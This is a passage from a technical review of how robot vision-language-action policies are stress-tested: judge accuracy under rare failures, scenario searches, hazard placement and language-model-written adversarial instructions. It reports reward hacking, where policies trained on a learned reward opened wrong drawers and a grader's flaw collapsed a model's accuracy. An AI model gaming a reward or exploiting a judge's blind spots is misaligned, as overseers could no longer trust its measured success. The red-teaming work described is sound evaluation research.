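GPT-4.1 caught most failures but raised many false alarms, while Gemini missed about half the failures on two of the tasks. In typical misses, an object almost reached the target, or the robot put a Coca-Cola can in the basket when the instruction named Pepsi.

If a judge's confidence were lower when it was wrong, a person could review only the low-confidence verdicts. But VISOR's judges were almost always highly confident. GPT-4.1 gave its chosen label an average probability of at least 0.98 on every task, and Gemini gave 0.9999 or more. The rank correlation between uncertainty and the size of the error was −0.02 to 0.22 for GPT-4.1 and 0.05 to 0.31 for Gemini, too weak to separate good verdicts from bad. RoboJev's probabilities are more useful on its own robot, where they differ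 from the observed success rates by about 3 percentage points on average. In the unseen settings, the average difference is 15 points.

### When failures are rare

A judge looks more useful on a balanced test set than it is on a policy that rarely fails. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 rollouts fail and that the judge is right 77% of the time on successes and failures alike. It flags 77 of the 100 failures, but also 23% of the 9,900 successes, which is 2,277 rollouts. Only 77 of the 2,354 flags, or about 3%, are correct. Counting every flag as a failure would give a failure rate of 24% instead of 1%.

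The table repeats the calculation for two better judges. In the Guardian paper's own tests, Guardian caught 76% of failed executions and wrongly flagged 9% of successful ones as failures, though some of those tests resembled its training data. The last column assumes that RoboJev's 95.2% holds for both failed and successful executions.

| True failure rate | Real failures among flags: 77% on both classes | 76% caught, 9% false alarms | 95.2% on both classes |
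|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 69% | 85% | 93% |
| 3% | 9% | 21% | 38% |
| 1% | 3% | 8% | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.8% | 2% |

The share of flags that are real failures depends mainly on the judge's false-alarm rate, because nearly all the rollouts are successes. If 1% of rollouts fail and the judge catches 77% of those failures, it can wrongly flag no more than about 0.8% of successes for at least half its flags to be real.

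### Errors that a search can exploit

The figures in the table assume that the tester samples scenes at random. An optimiser rewarded whenever the judge reports a failure will favour scenes that the judge wrongly labels as failures. Suppose reflections on a glossy table make a correctly placed bowl look tilted. The optimiser will propose more glossy tables, and the share of reported failures that are real will fall below the figures above.

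*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty graders in language-model training, finds that grading errors do damage only if they are systematic and the optimiser can reach whatever triggers them. Training with one grader that wrongly rewarded the word "python" reduced a model's share of correct answers from 85.6% to 0.6%. The model did not exploit an error that occurred only half the time. A scenario search can directly create the conditions that trigger a visual judge's errors. The search by Zhao and colleagues, described earlier, controlled the camera, the lamp and the colour of the table. It relied on the simulator's goal check, but a visual judge using the same camera would have been exposed to changes in all three.

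The closest measurements come from training policies rather than from scenario search. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers, using Robometer's score as the reward. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts that opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. When the simulator supplied the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error. On a physical arm, the policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 10.0% for those trained on the simulator's signal.

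Given one success and one failure, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time, which would be good enough for an ordinary accuracy check. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, that fell to 54%, barely above chance. These numbers do not transfer from policy training to failure search, because policy training exploits failures that the judge scores as successes, while failure search exploits successes that it scores as failures. In both cases, though, the optimiser concentrates on the cases where the judge is weakest.

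### Remedies and their costs

More cameras can reveal what one view hides, but they can also make judgments worse. In tests by Pacaud and colleagues, accuracy on executed actions rose from 0.72 with one view to 0.83 with several, but only to 0.74 when they pasted the views into a single image. *RoboWorld* (2026), which judged rollouts in a learned simulator, got worse success judgments after adding the wrist camera, whose images contained more visual errors. In FailBench, judges still did poorly on the assembly tasks with three cameras. Cropping the images to the decisive region raised Gemini 3 Flash's average by 2.3 points but required another model call per rollout. A majority vote of three models gained about two points and tripled the cost.

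For a search in simulation, an easier protection is to replay each rollout and render the judge's images from a fixed camera under standard lighting, so that the optimiser cannot change what the judge sees. Luo and colleagues did something similar for distracting objects. They re-rendered each rollout with every object not named in the instruction returned to its starting position, then scored the new images. Training on those scores raised wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9 points. On a physical robot, the equivalent is a separate camera that the search never moves.

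Human review of flagged rollouts removes the false alarms. At half a minute per rollout, a person would need about 20 hours to review the 2,354 flagged rollouts in the example, compared with 83 hours for all 10,000. But this review would miss the 23 failures that the judge passed. Those failures are among 7,646 passed rollouts, so a reviewer who also checked 1,000 of these at random would find about three failures on average.

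Calibrating the judge means labelling some rollouts by hand, measuring the judge's error rates on them and adjusting its threshold. Like random testing, this requires many rollouts when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 1%, someone must watch about 10,000 rollouts to collect 100 failures.

The measured error rates also go out of date when the policy changes. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, trained a simulated arm to place a cube in a tray, using only successes that the simulator had confirmed. Success rose from 66.8% to 97.0%. In some of the failures, the gripper was still holding the cube over the tray. The same judge accepted 31.1% of these failures without the training and 50.0% after it, because the cube was now more often below the tray's rim, which hid the gap under it from the camera. In a separate test, the judge accepted 148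 of 160 cubes held below the rim and none of 160 held above it. The original diagnostic set for that camera contained only the higher position, so it did not reveal this problem.

With known error rates, a tester can correct the overall failure rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a formula from medical testing, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes for failures:

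corrected failure rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (share of failures caught − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (0.2354 − 0.23)/(0.77 − 0.23) = 0.01, the true failure rate. But a calibrated false-alarm rate of 22% instead of 23% would give 2.8%, and 24% would give a negative rate. Estimating the false-alarm rate to within one point takes about 6,800 labelled successes, and the corrected failure rate would still be uncertain by nearly two points. The tester could instead label 10,000 random rollouts and count the failures directly, with a relative error of 10%. The correction works well for weak policies, because at a failure rate of 40% the same one-point mistake shifts the answer by only about one point. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the denominator approaches zero.

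The formula cannot be used to tell which flagged failures are real. It also does not apply to scenes an optimiser has chosen, where the judge's error rates may be far higher than on the calibration set. A person or a check of the simulator's state has to confirm a failure from such a search before a developer acts on it.

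## Searching the layout, lighting and physics of a scene

A tester can describe most scenes for a robot arm as a list of numbers, such as object coordinates, lamp brightness and surface friction. Methods for searching these numbers differ in how many failures they find with a given number of rollouts, how varied those failures are, and whether any robot could have succeeded in the scenes they find.

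### Random scenes and impossible scenes

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) built *VLATest*, one of the first random scene generators for VLAs. It varies ten things, including the type, position and orientation of each object, the number of distracting objects, the light intensity and the camera's pose. They ran 78,604 simulated rollouts with seven policies released between 2022 and 2024, which took more than 580 GPU-hours, or about 27 seconds of GPU time per rollout. The policies did poorly on all four tasks, and did worse with more distracting objects, different lighting or a different camera pose.

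A random generator can produce tasks that no robot could complete, such as balancing an apple on a ball or fitting one inside a Coke can. It may also start with one object already on top of another when the task is to put it there, so the task is complete before the robot moves. To avoid these problems, Wang and colleagues listed impossible object pairs by hand and required a minimum distance between objects.

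A physically possible scene can still be too extreme to be useful. Zhao and colleagues counted a scene as usable if the policy both succeeded and failed in it during four rollouts. When they sampled all 25 parameters evenly across their full ranges, an average of 0 out of 800 scenes were usable for π0-FAST, 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and 179 for π0.5 over three trials. The two weaker policies, π0-FAST and OpenVLA-OFT, failed in almost every scene. With 25 parameters, nearly every random scene has several extreme values, since the chance that all 25 fall in the middle half of their ranges is about 1 in 34 million.

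The usual alternative is to sample scenes from a narrow range around the standard layout. Most of these scenes are solvable, but they resemble one another. Zhao and colleagues found that they caused few failures in the two stronger policies.

### Learning where failures lie

A search can do better than random sampling by learning from its earlier rollouts. *FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) tested four VLAs on picking up one of seven objects from a simulated table. Its search varies the object, its position and its orientation. At first, it draws a batch of random candidates and runs the one that differs most from every scene tried so far. Once it has recorded both a success and a failure, it trains a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote on whether a new scene will cause a failure, and retrains it after every rollout.

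One version of the search runs the most unusual candidate that the forest expects to fail. Another gives each candidate a score:

score = α × predicted failure probability + (1 − α) × distance from earlier scenes

The search explores first and concentrates on likely failures later, because the weight α rises from 0 to 0.85 as it runs. The table gives the share of 200 scenes in which each policy failed, averaged over ten searches.

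| Policy | Random scenes | Spread-out scenes, no forest | Best version with a forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| EO-1 | 36.7% | 38.0% | 60.0% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 35.6% | 36.5% | 65.3% |
| π0 | 54.0% | 55.5% | 73.7% |
| OpenVLA | 95.3% | 95.7% | 97.5% |

Spreading the scenes out added almost nothing, because evenly spread scenes, like random ones, hit failures in proportion to how much of the space the failures occupy. The improvement came from the forest, except with OpenVLA, which failed nearly everywhere. This scenario space is small, however, and a forest would probably need far more than 200 rollouts to learn where a policy fails in a 25-dimensional one.

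Testers sometimes want to know where success turns into failure, for example to set a weight limit. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) searched for this boundary using a scripted pick-and-place controller rather than a learned policy. It varied eight parameters: friction, the object's mass, size, shape, centre of mass and placement, the number of obstacles, and the error in the robot's joint positions. Kim first ran 10,000 evenly spread scenarios on a Franka arm with a two-fingered gripper, and another 10,000 with fewer parameters on a UR5e arm with a suction gripper. Kim then divided each continuous parameter's range into ten bins, kept the part of the range where the Franka succeeded 30–70% of the time, and ran 10,000 more scenarios within those narrowed ranges.

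Only 31.1% of the second stage's scenarios fell in the boundary zone, although Kim expected about 40% from sampling evenly inside the same box. This is probably because Kim chose the bins one parameter at a time. A mass that gives 50% success on average may give 90% with a rough object and 10% with a slippery one, so combining such values may not produce a scenario near the boundary.

Kim also fitted a statistical model that predicts failure from the parameters. Given one failure and one success, the model gave the failure the higher risk 75.4% of the time after the first stage and 78.0% after the second. Kim lists only one evenly spread campaign of 10,000 runs for the Franka, so the gain may come from having twice as much data rather than from where the new scenarios were. A simpler version of the model gives the friction μ at which the Franka succeeds half the time, for an object of mass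 m in kilograms:

μ = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

The formula gives 0.43 for a 0.1 kg object and 0.82 for a 1 kg object, although Kim's text gives 0.62 for the heavier one. The formula is easy to turn into an operating rule, but it averages over the other six parameters as Kim sampled them, so a factory with no obstacles or better-calibrated joints would have a different boundary.

Learning from earlier trials can also help when a tester wants to measure a policy's performance rather than collect failures. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes a method that fits a probabilistic model of performance across the test conditions and uses it to choose the next trial. The method characterised policies accurately with at least 20–40% fewer trials than random testing. It runs trials wherever the model is uncertain, including under conditions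 where the policy turns out to succeed.

### Quality diversity, step by step

Searches that reward only failure tend to return many versions of the same failure. Quality diversity methods divide the possible solutions into categories and keep the best one found in each. Zhao and colleagues applied these methods to VLAs in a search they call Q-DEG.

At the start of each round, CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) samples eight scenes from a bell-shaped distribution. It then moves the distribution towards the scenes that scored best and stretches it in the directions where they lay. For instance, if the policy fails when the camera moves left while the lamp moves right, later batches will contain more scenes with both changes together. CMA-ES needs only the scores, so it works with any simulator and any policy.

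Some of the eight scenes will contradict the instruction. For each of these, the repair step searches for the smallest change in coordinates that makes the scene match the instruction. Q-DEG subtracts the squared size of this change from the scene's score, which steers CMA-ES toward valid layouts.

The policy then runs four times in each repaired scene. Q-DEG records the share of failures, P, but sets P to zero if all four rollouts fail. It also records the activity of the policy's last hidden layer at the start of the rollout, before the robot moves. For π0.5 this is a list of 1,024 numbers, called a policy embedding. Q-DEG compresses it to two numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. The two numbers retain about half the variation.

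These two numbers are coordinates on a grid of 100 by 100 cells, called the archive. Scenes that produce similar initial responses from the policy fall in the same cell. The search aims to maximise the sum of the highest P found in each cell, so a second scene in an occupied cell adds to the sum only if it is harder than the first. With 800 scenes, the search can fill at most 8% of the 10,000 cells.

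Scoring each scene by its improvement on the best one in its cell would give CMA-ES mostly zeros, because P can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Q-DEG instead gives every cell a threshold t that starts at zero. A scene's score, before the repair penalty, is P − t, and the threshold then rises:

new t = 0.9t + 0.1 × (the larger of P and t)

If several scenes with P = 0.75 land in one cell, the first scores 0.75 and raises the threshold to 0.075, so the next scores 0.675. The fifth scores 0.49, less than the 0.5 that a scene with P = 0.5 would score in an empty cell. CMA-ES then gets a higher score for an easier scene of a new kind than for another hard scene of the same kind.

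When no scene in a batch has a positive score, Q-DEG picks an occupied cell and restarts CMA-ES around the hardest scene in that cell. This way, an unusual scene found early can lead to others that CMA-ES would not have reached from the standard layout.

With 3,200 rollouts per search, Q-DEG and a version of CMA-ES that rewarded only failure both found hundreds of usable scenes. They found similar numbers for π0-FAST and OpenVLA-OFT, but Q-DEG's scenes were more varied. For π0.5, the hardest of the three policies to break, Q-DEG also found more usable scenes, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to its restarts from varied scenes. Q-DEG's more varied scenes were no harder for OpenVLA-OFT, which succeeded in 47.2% of rollouts in them and 45.8% in the CMA-ES scenes, compared with 96.2% on the standard tasks.

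Some scenes will count as usable by chance. π0.5 fails 1.6% of the time on the standard tasks. If those failures were spread evenly, about 6% of standard scenes, or about 50 out of 800, would produce at least one failure in four rollouts. Rerunning the scenes in the archive would help a tester tell which ones are really hard.

### Scenes that always fail

Zhao and colleagues gave a score of zero to scenes where the policy always failed. This left them with successful rollouts to train on, and that training made the policies more robust. The rule also removes many impossible scenes without requiring a definition of "impossible". For example, if the camera has turned so far that the bowl is out of view, no policy can succeed, so the scene scores zero and the search moves elsewhere.

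But the rule also removes very hard scenes that are still possible, because four rollouts cannot reliably distinguish a scene where the policy always fails from one where it fails nine times in ten.

| True failure rate in a scene | Chance that all four rollouts fail and the scene scores zero |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6% |
| 75% | 32% |
| 90% | 66% |
| 95% | 81% |
| 100% | 100% |

The archive therefore leaves out most of the worst failures. This matters if a developer uses it to map the policy's weaknesses, one of the uses Zhao and colleagues suggest. Regions where the policy always succeeds and regions where it always fails both score zero, and the search avoids both. A simple remedy would be to store the scenes with four failures in a separate list and check whether another controller, or a person operating the robot, can complete them.

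Kim tested a scripted controller and seven VLAs, including versions of GR00T N1.6, π0 and OpenVLA, on 68 industrial pick-and-place scenarios. The controller completed all 68, so the tasks were possible, but none of the VLAs completed any. Q-DEG would have scored every scenario zero for every VLA.

Kim's search did not necessarily find 68 weaknesses, because the VLAs also failed in all 20 ordinary scenarios, with standard objects and lighting. One VLA, a GR00T N1.6 model that Kim had trained on LIBERO data, succeeded 97.65% of the time in LIBERO's own simulator. Kim attributes the failures to differences in images, physics and objects between the two simulators. A fault in the software that connects the VLAs to the new simulator could also cause them, and Kim suspects that one model, SmolVLA, collided in 66 scenarios because its movements were on the wrong scale. The scripted controller's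 success shows that the tasks are possible, but it does not test the camera images or the conversion of a VLA's outputs into joint movements. When a policy fails in every scene, a tester should first look for a cause that the scenes share.

The 68 scenarios were also much easier than the space Kim had searched. On the Franka, the scripted controller succeeded in all 68, but in only 33.3% of the evenly spread scenarios. Some of the failed scenarios may have been impossible for any controller with that gripper, such as lifting a heavy, slippery object.

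### A learned search policy

Rollouts take up most of the resources in all these searches. In *RoboMD*, Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024) replaced most of them with predictions. They first ran the robot under a limited set of variations, such as different table colours and light levels, and labelled each rollout as a success or a failure. They then trained a network to convert an image and a short text into an embedding of 512 numbers. Training moves the embeddings of rollouts with the same outcome closer together and those with different outcomes further apart, so that failures form clusters.

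A second program searches this space by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by rewards. At each step it chooses a point, finds the nearest labelled rollout and uses that rollout's outcome, without moving a robot or running a simulator. It earns a reward for each failure, but the reward shrinks with distance from the labelled data and each time the program repeats a choice. Once trained, the program can rank variations, including untested ones, by how likely they are to cause a failure.

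Sagar and colleagues tested RoboMD mainly on small policies trained for single simulated tasks, such as lifting a cube or stacking blocks. Given 500 pairs of cases, each with one success and one failure, RoboMD ranked the failure as riskier 80.7% of the time on average. GPT-4o, the best of three general-purpose VLMs from 2024, reached 54.3% after seeing five examples, barely better than guessing. The learning algorithm mattered as much as the embedding, as a search program trained with SAC instead scored only 52.2%.

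RoboMD was less accurate on variations it had not seen, at 61% to 80% across four simulated tasks. It also correctly ranked four objects by how likely a physical UR5e arm was to fail with them, though one of the objects, bread, was new to RoboMD. This ranking is weak evidence, because a random order of four objects would be right one time in 24.

However, RoboMD copies its outcomes from the nearest labelled rollout, so it cannot discover a kind of failure that nothing in the labelled data suggests. If nobody has tried a transparent cup, for instance, the nearest example may be an opaque cup that the robot grasped easily. Sagar and colleagues point out that some points in the embedding space may not correspond to any physically possible scene. A tester therefore has to build and run a predicted failure before counting it, whereas Q-DEG's archive contains only results from the simulator.

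### Putting a hazard in the robot's way

The searches described so far count a rollout as a failure if the robot does not complete its task. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched for harm instead. It added a single object to an ordinary LIBERO scene without changing the instruction, then checked whether the robot did something unsafe with the object. A violation could be a momentary event such as a collision, repeated contact, or one event followed by another.

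Zhang and colleagues used the robot's movements to decide where to place the object. They first recorded normal rollouts and found the areas where the gripper travelled, grasped or moved back and forth. They then placed the object in one of these areas and ran the policy. If nothing unsafe happened, they moved the object 1 cm across the table towards the nearest point on the gripper's path. When the aim was to make the robot grasp the wrong thing, they instead moved it towards the nearest place where the gripper had closed. They repeated this up to ten times and halved the step whenever the new position was physically invalid.

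Six VLAs behaved unsafely in 64.9% to 95.5% of the resulting rollouts. Violations at a single moment were the easiest to cause, averaging above 95%, compared with 88.9% for repeated events and 66.1% for sequences. Without the adjustments, the starting positions triggered violations in only 38.7% to 57.0% of single trials, depending on the policy. Scenes adjusted for one policy also triggered more violations in other policies than the starting positions did, by about ten percentage points on average. A tester could therefore reuse hazards found with one policy as starting points for the next.

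More capable policies behaved unsafely more often in hazardous scenes. OpenVLA succeeded in 76.5% of ordinary scenes and behaved unsafely in 64.9% of hazardous ones, while its improved version, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded in 97.1% and behaved unsafely in 90.5%. This may be because a robot that reliably follows the expected path will also reliably run into an object placed on it, while a robot that wanders may miss both the target and the hazard. In most of the unsafe rollouts, the robot either completed the task or at least touched the right objects.

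Zhang and colleagues placed the hazard, checked that the task was still possible, and then assumed that moving only the hazard would leave a safe way to complete it. This is plausible for a cup beside the path, but less certain for an object that covers the target. In one group of scenes, none of the six policies completed the task, because the robots went for the hazard instead of the objects in the instruction. The search still counted these scenes, whereas Q-DEG's rule would have excluded them.

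The same weakness appeared on two physical setups with Franka arms running π0 and π0.5. The policies succeeded in over 90% of trials on three simple tasks, such as putting a carrot on a bowl. When Zhang and colleagues put a knife on the target object or cups along the arm's path, the robots grasped the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80% of trials.

### What counts as a different failure

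If a gripper closes 3 cm to the left of a bowl on a red table and then does the same on a blue table, a developer would probably call this one failure. A search may count it as two, depending on how it measures diversity.

To compare the methods, Zhao and colleagues passed the first image of each scene through DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, and calculated the average distance between the outputs. This is a fairer test than counting cells in Q-DEG's own archive, because Q-DEG did not optimise for this distance. But the distance rises whenever the table changes colour or the camera moves, even if the policy fails for the same reason.

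Grouping scenes by the policy's embedding has the advantage of filtering out changes that don't affect the policy. If π0.5 responds identically to red and blue tables, the two scenes share a cell. But Q-DEG records the embedding before the robot moves, so it describes how the policy first represents the scene, not how it later fails. One cell can therefore contain both a missed grasp and a dropped bowl, while the same missed grasp can appear in several cells. The cells are also unnamed and differ between policies, so a developer cannot use them to tell which kinds of failure a new version has fixed.

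Kanwal and colleagues measured the share of table positions that objects visited during failed rollouts. For GR00T N1.6, the guided search raised this share from 78.2% to 83.0%, while failures in 200 scenes rose from about 71 to about 131. Most of the extra failures therefore covered parts of the table where random testing had already found some. Their other measure, the share of the seven objects with at least one failure, was above 95% even for random testing, so it was of little use for comparing the methods.

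Categories written by people are the easiest to act on. RedVLA sorts its scenes by the kind of harm, such as damage to the robot or misuse of a dangerous item. ROBOGATE sorts failures by what went wrong. Across both stages of the search, Kim found that the Franka's failures were 38% timeouts, 27% dropped objects, 20% collisions and 15% missed grasps, while every failure of the suction gripper was a missed grasp. Each category suggests a different repair. But people have to think of the categories in advance, and a single label such as "missed grasp" can cover failures with different causes, such as glare on the object and a badly placed camera.

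A tester can combine these measures by using the embedding to guide the search and then sorting the failures by what the robot did wrong. The sorting needs an oracle that records more than success or failure.

### Why a count of failures is not a failure rate

Kanwal and colleagues write in their abstract that GR00T N1.6's success rate "dropped from 64.4% to 34.7%". The policy was the same in both cases, but the first figure comes from random scenes and the second from scenes that the search selected as likely to cause failures. The failure rate of Kim's scripted controller instead fell, from 67% in the evenly spread scenarios to 36% in those near the boundary, also with no change to the controller.

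Random scenes don't give real-world failure rates either. In FATE-VLA's random scenes, a spoon is as likely as an apple and the far corner of the table is as likely as the middle, so a failure rate of 35.6% describes how much of this artificial space causes failures. A search might find 300 failing scenes with a tilted camera and three with a cup in front of the bowl. In a factory with bolted-down cameras, a cup in front of the bowl could cause nearly all the failures.

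Failure counts from a search can also be misleading as a way to compare two policies. EO-1 failed in 36.7% of random scenes and GR00T N1.6 in 35.6%. Under the best guided search for each, GR00T N1.6 failed more often, at 65.3% compared with 60.0%. This may be because its failures are concentrated in regions that a random forest can learn easily. Such failures are easier to find, and may be easier to fix, but they are not necessarily more common.

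## Test cases written by language models

The searches in the previous section mostly vary numbers, such as an object's coordinates or a lamp's brightness. Such numbers can't capture the wording of an instruction or an idea like "a messy counter", but a language model can write these test cases directly. It can reword an instruction without changing the scene or goal, fill a new scene with objects, or invent a new task with its own goal. A program can easily check that a lamp's brightness is within range, but it is much harder to check that a reworded instruction still means the same thing or that a robot could carry out an invented task.

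### Rewording the instruction

Robot policies train on instructions that vary very little in wording. LIBERO, for example, pairs many demonstrations of each task with a single instruction. In *Let's Talk About Language! Investigating Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*, Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues paraphrased the instructions of a set of LIBERO tasks and found that minor changes in sentence structure can cut OpenVLA's success rate by over 50%.

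*Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models* (Karnik, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents ERT, a method that automates the search for instruction wordings that make a robot fail. ERT gives GPT-4o a picture of the scene and a short label for the task, such as "turn_off_light". GPT-4o writes five sets of instructions, and ERT keeps the set whose instructions differ most from one another. The robot then attempts each instruction from a range of starting layouts. ERT includes the failed instructions as examples in the next prompt, so that the next batch resembles them.

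3D-Diffuser, the first policy tested, succeeded 90% of the time with the human-written instructions of CALVIN, a simulated benchmark, but 53% of the time with ERT's instructions. When GPT-4o simply rephrased CALVIN's instructions, the success rate was 66.9%. On RLBench, a benchmark that builds its instructions from templates, success fell from 79% with the benchmark's instructions to 3% with ERT's. OpenVLA, a much larger policy, picked up a Coke can in 76.0% of trials with the benchmark's instruction and 30.8% with ERT's.

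On RLBench and with OpenVLA, Karnik and colleagues tested only ERT's first batch of instructions, which GPT-4o wrote before the robot had attempted anything, because that batch already caused so many failures. The drops in success there therefore did not come from a search. On CALVIN, instructions written with feedback from 3D-Diffuser's failures lowered its success further. The same instructions also caused many failures in GR-1, which the search had not used, so the weaknesses were not specific to 3D-Diffuser.

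Karnik and colleagues saw no clear pattern in the wordings that made OpenVLA fail. For example, it succeeded when told to "approach the table, locate the soda can, and lift it carefully" but failed when told to "approach the table, extend your arm, and gently lift the can".

Srikanth, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation for Robust Robot Policies*, used quality diversity to collect failures in several styles of wording. Their method, Q-DIG, keeps an archive with eight cells, one for each style, such as step-by-step directions, rare words, slang and needless adverbs. In each round, Q-DIG takes an instruction from the archive and prompts GPT-4o to rewrite it in a chosen style, with a picture of the scene for context. One rewrite turned "push coke can" into "meticulously exert force upon the aluminum beverage container".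 The robot attempts each new instruction several times, and GPT-4o, now acting as a judge, assigns the instruction to a style. The archive keeps the highest-scoring instruction in each cell. If p is the policy's success rate with an instruction, then:

score = p(1 − p)

The score is highest when the robot succeeds half the time, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. An instruction that causes failure 80% of the time scores the same as one that does so 20% of the time, so the archive is not a list of the wordings that cause the most failures. Srikanth and colleagues chose this score to discourage unrealistic instructions that no longer describe the task.

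The experiments covered three policies on ten simulated tasks that all start from the same scene. The table shows success rates with the original instructions and with two new instructions per task from each method. Each instruction was run 50 times.

| Source of the instructions | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | GR00T N1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4% | 96.8% | 77.0% |
| Rephrased by GPT-4o | 90.3% | 90.7% | 28.2% |
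| ERT | 66.2% | 62.3% | 18.1% |
| Q-DIG | 63.9% | 67.5% | 33.7% |

Q-DIG caused fewer failures than ERT in two of the three policies, as expected from a search that selects for mixed outcomes, but it covered more styles of instruction. On these tasks it filled 97% of the style cells, compared with 33% for ERT and 36% for plain rephrasing. Part of this lead is built in, because Q-DIG's prompts name the styles and the same GPT-4o judge sorts the results. Still, the comparison shows how narrow a language model's output can be without such guidance. The rephrased instructions scored highest on a standard measure of how little their words overlap, so a set of instructions can vary widely in wording and still contain few kinds of instruction.

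In *Uncovering Linguistic Fragility in Vision-Language-Action Models via Diversity-Aware Red Teaming*, Tong, He and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write instructions, rewarding it when the robot failed in simulation. Their method, DAERT, keeps the model from settling on a few phrasings by building on the evaluation of a uniform policy, which chooses among its options with equal probability. DAERT's instructions reduced the average success rate of π0 and OpenVLA from 93.33% to 5.85%.

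The size of such a drop depends partly on how much the writer may change the original instruction. Wu's *SABER* describes an attack that can make only a limited number of small edits to an instruction, and that reduced success by 20.6% across six VLAs. The two results come from different policies and tests, so the edit limit is only one possible reason for the gap. But a tester who reports a drop in success should also report how much the attack could change the wording.

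### Whether the meaning survives

ERT relies on prompting to preserve the meaning of the task. It instructs GPT-4o to describe the task correctly, in words a human user might choose, while making the instruction challenging for the robot. These aims can conflict, since GPT-4o could most easily make the robot fail by describing a different task.

Some of the published examples changed the task. For the task of pushing an object into a drawer, one ERT instruction was "start by identifying the drawer and open it fully". The policy succeeded in 7.29% of trials, but a robot that followed this instruction perfectly would also have failed the benchmark's check. Karnik and colleagues also list ten instructions for picking up the Coke can and describe them as accurate, but four of them don't mention lifting it. In one, the robot is told only to "carefully reach for the middle of the red can", and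 OpenVLA's attempt counted as a failure.

These errors do not account for the result. OpenVLA succeeded with three of the ten listed instructions (30%) and with two of the six that do ask for the can to be lifted or picked up (33%), so removing the doubtful instructions hardly changes the success rate in this sample. Ten examples are too few to estimate how often ERT changes the task.

To test how natural the instructions sounded, Srikanth and colleagues showed 40 people pictures of a task's start and goal, along with one instruction from each method, and asked them to rank the instructions by how human they seemed. Q-DIG's average rank was 1.67, compared with 2.10 for plain rephrasing and 2.24 for ERT. On a separate seven-point scale, Q-DIG scored 1.07 points higher than ERT but not significantly higher than rephrasing. An instruction can sound natural and still be wrong for the task, such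 as "Pick up the sponge" when the task is about a can.

Q-DIG's score offers some protection against invalid instructions, because an instruction scores zero if the robot never completes the original task with it. This works only if the policy's actions depend on the instruction. A policy that pushes the can regardless of the instruction will sometimes do so when told to pick up the sponge, and the invalid instruction will earn a positive score.

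A more direct check is to show a person the scene and the new instruction, without the original, ask which objects should end up where, and compare the answer with the goal predicate. Q-DIG's archive holds at most eight instructions per task, so a person could check the full set for ten tasks, up to 80 instructions, in an afternoon.

### Policies that ignore the instruction

A policy that ignores its instructions will pass any test that only rewords them. Srikanth and colleagues found this problem in LIBERO-Spatial, a set of tasks in which each starting arrangement of objects belongs to one task. The VLAs had learned to recognise the arrangement and could solve the tasks from the images alone. The team therefore used LIBERO-Goal, where every task starts from the same scene and only the instruction specifies which task to do.

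Zhan, Chen and colleagues, in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*, call the underlying problem "modality collapse", in which strong visual habits overwhelm the weaker signal from the instruction. It can produce opposite test results depending on the scene. Rewording the instruction makes no difference when the scene makes the task obvious, but when the scene allows several tasks, the policy may fall back on a habit and do the wrong one.

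*VoLo* (Chen, Hadfield and colleagues, 2026) presents 126 simulated tasks designed to defeat habits such as always putting everything in the bin. A robot with that habit will fail when told to move every item except the cans. π0.5 succeeded in 12.57% of trials. In one illustrated case, it ignored the restrictions in the instruction and put all the objects into the same bowl. The tasks also require many steps and precise movements, so the low success rate does not measure language understanding alone.

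Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, separate the two causes more cleanly. Every scene in their benchmark offers several plausible tasks, and the simulator records whether a robot that failed its own task completed one of the others. With S as the share of rollouts that complete the right task and D as the share that complete a wrong one, they define:

language-following rate = S / (S + D)

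For π0.5, this rate was 87.6% on familiar tasks but 44.1% on tasks with object categories absent from the benchmark's training data. π0.5 succeeded in 26.4% of the unfamiliar tasks, so the formula implies that it completed a wrong task in about a third of its attempts. An ordinary goal check would record those attempts only as failures.

The success rate needs a baseline, because a policy that picks a task at random will sometimes pick the right one. With four equally likely tasks in the scene, it would do so 25% of the time. A tester can measure the baseline by running the policy with a blank instruction, and again with an instruction for another task in the same scene. If a policy completes the original task in 95% of trials with the original wording, 93% with new wordings and 90% with no instruction, the 93% is almost no evidence of how well the policy handles language.

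### Generating scenes and tasks

Rewording the instruction for a possible task leaves the task possible, but a new scene may be unstable and a new task may be impossible. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which a language model writes the scenes and tasks, and a program sends errors back to the model for repair.

To create a scene, the language model receives a theme, such as "messy counter", and a catalogue with the name and dimensions of every available object. It selects objects and writes spatial relations between them, such as an apple on a plate. A solver converts these relations into positions, placing supporting objects before those that rest on them. The pipeline then simulates the scene under gravity for 300 steps. If an object moves more than a set distance, typically 2 cm, the pipeline reports the error to the language model, for example that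 the apple fell off the plate and moved 15 cm. The model revises its plan, and the process repeats.

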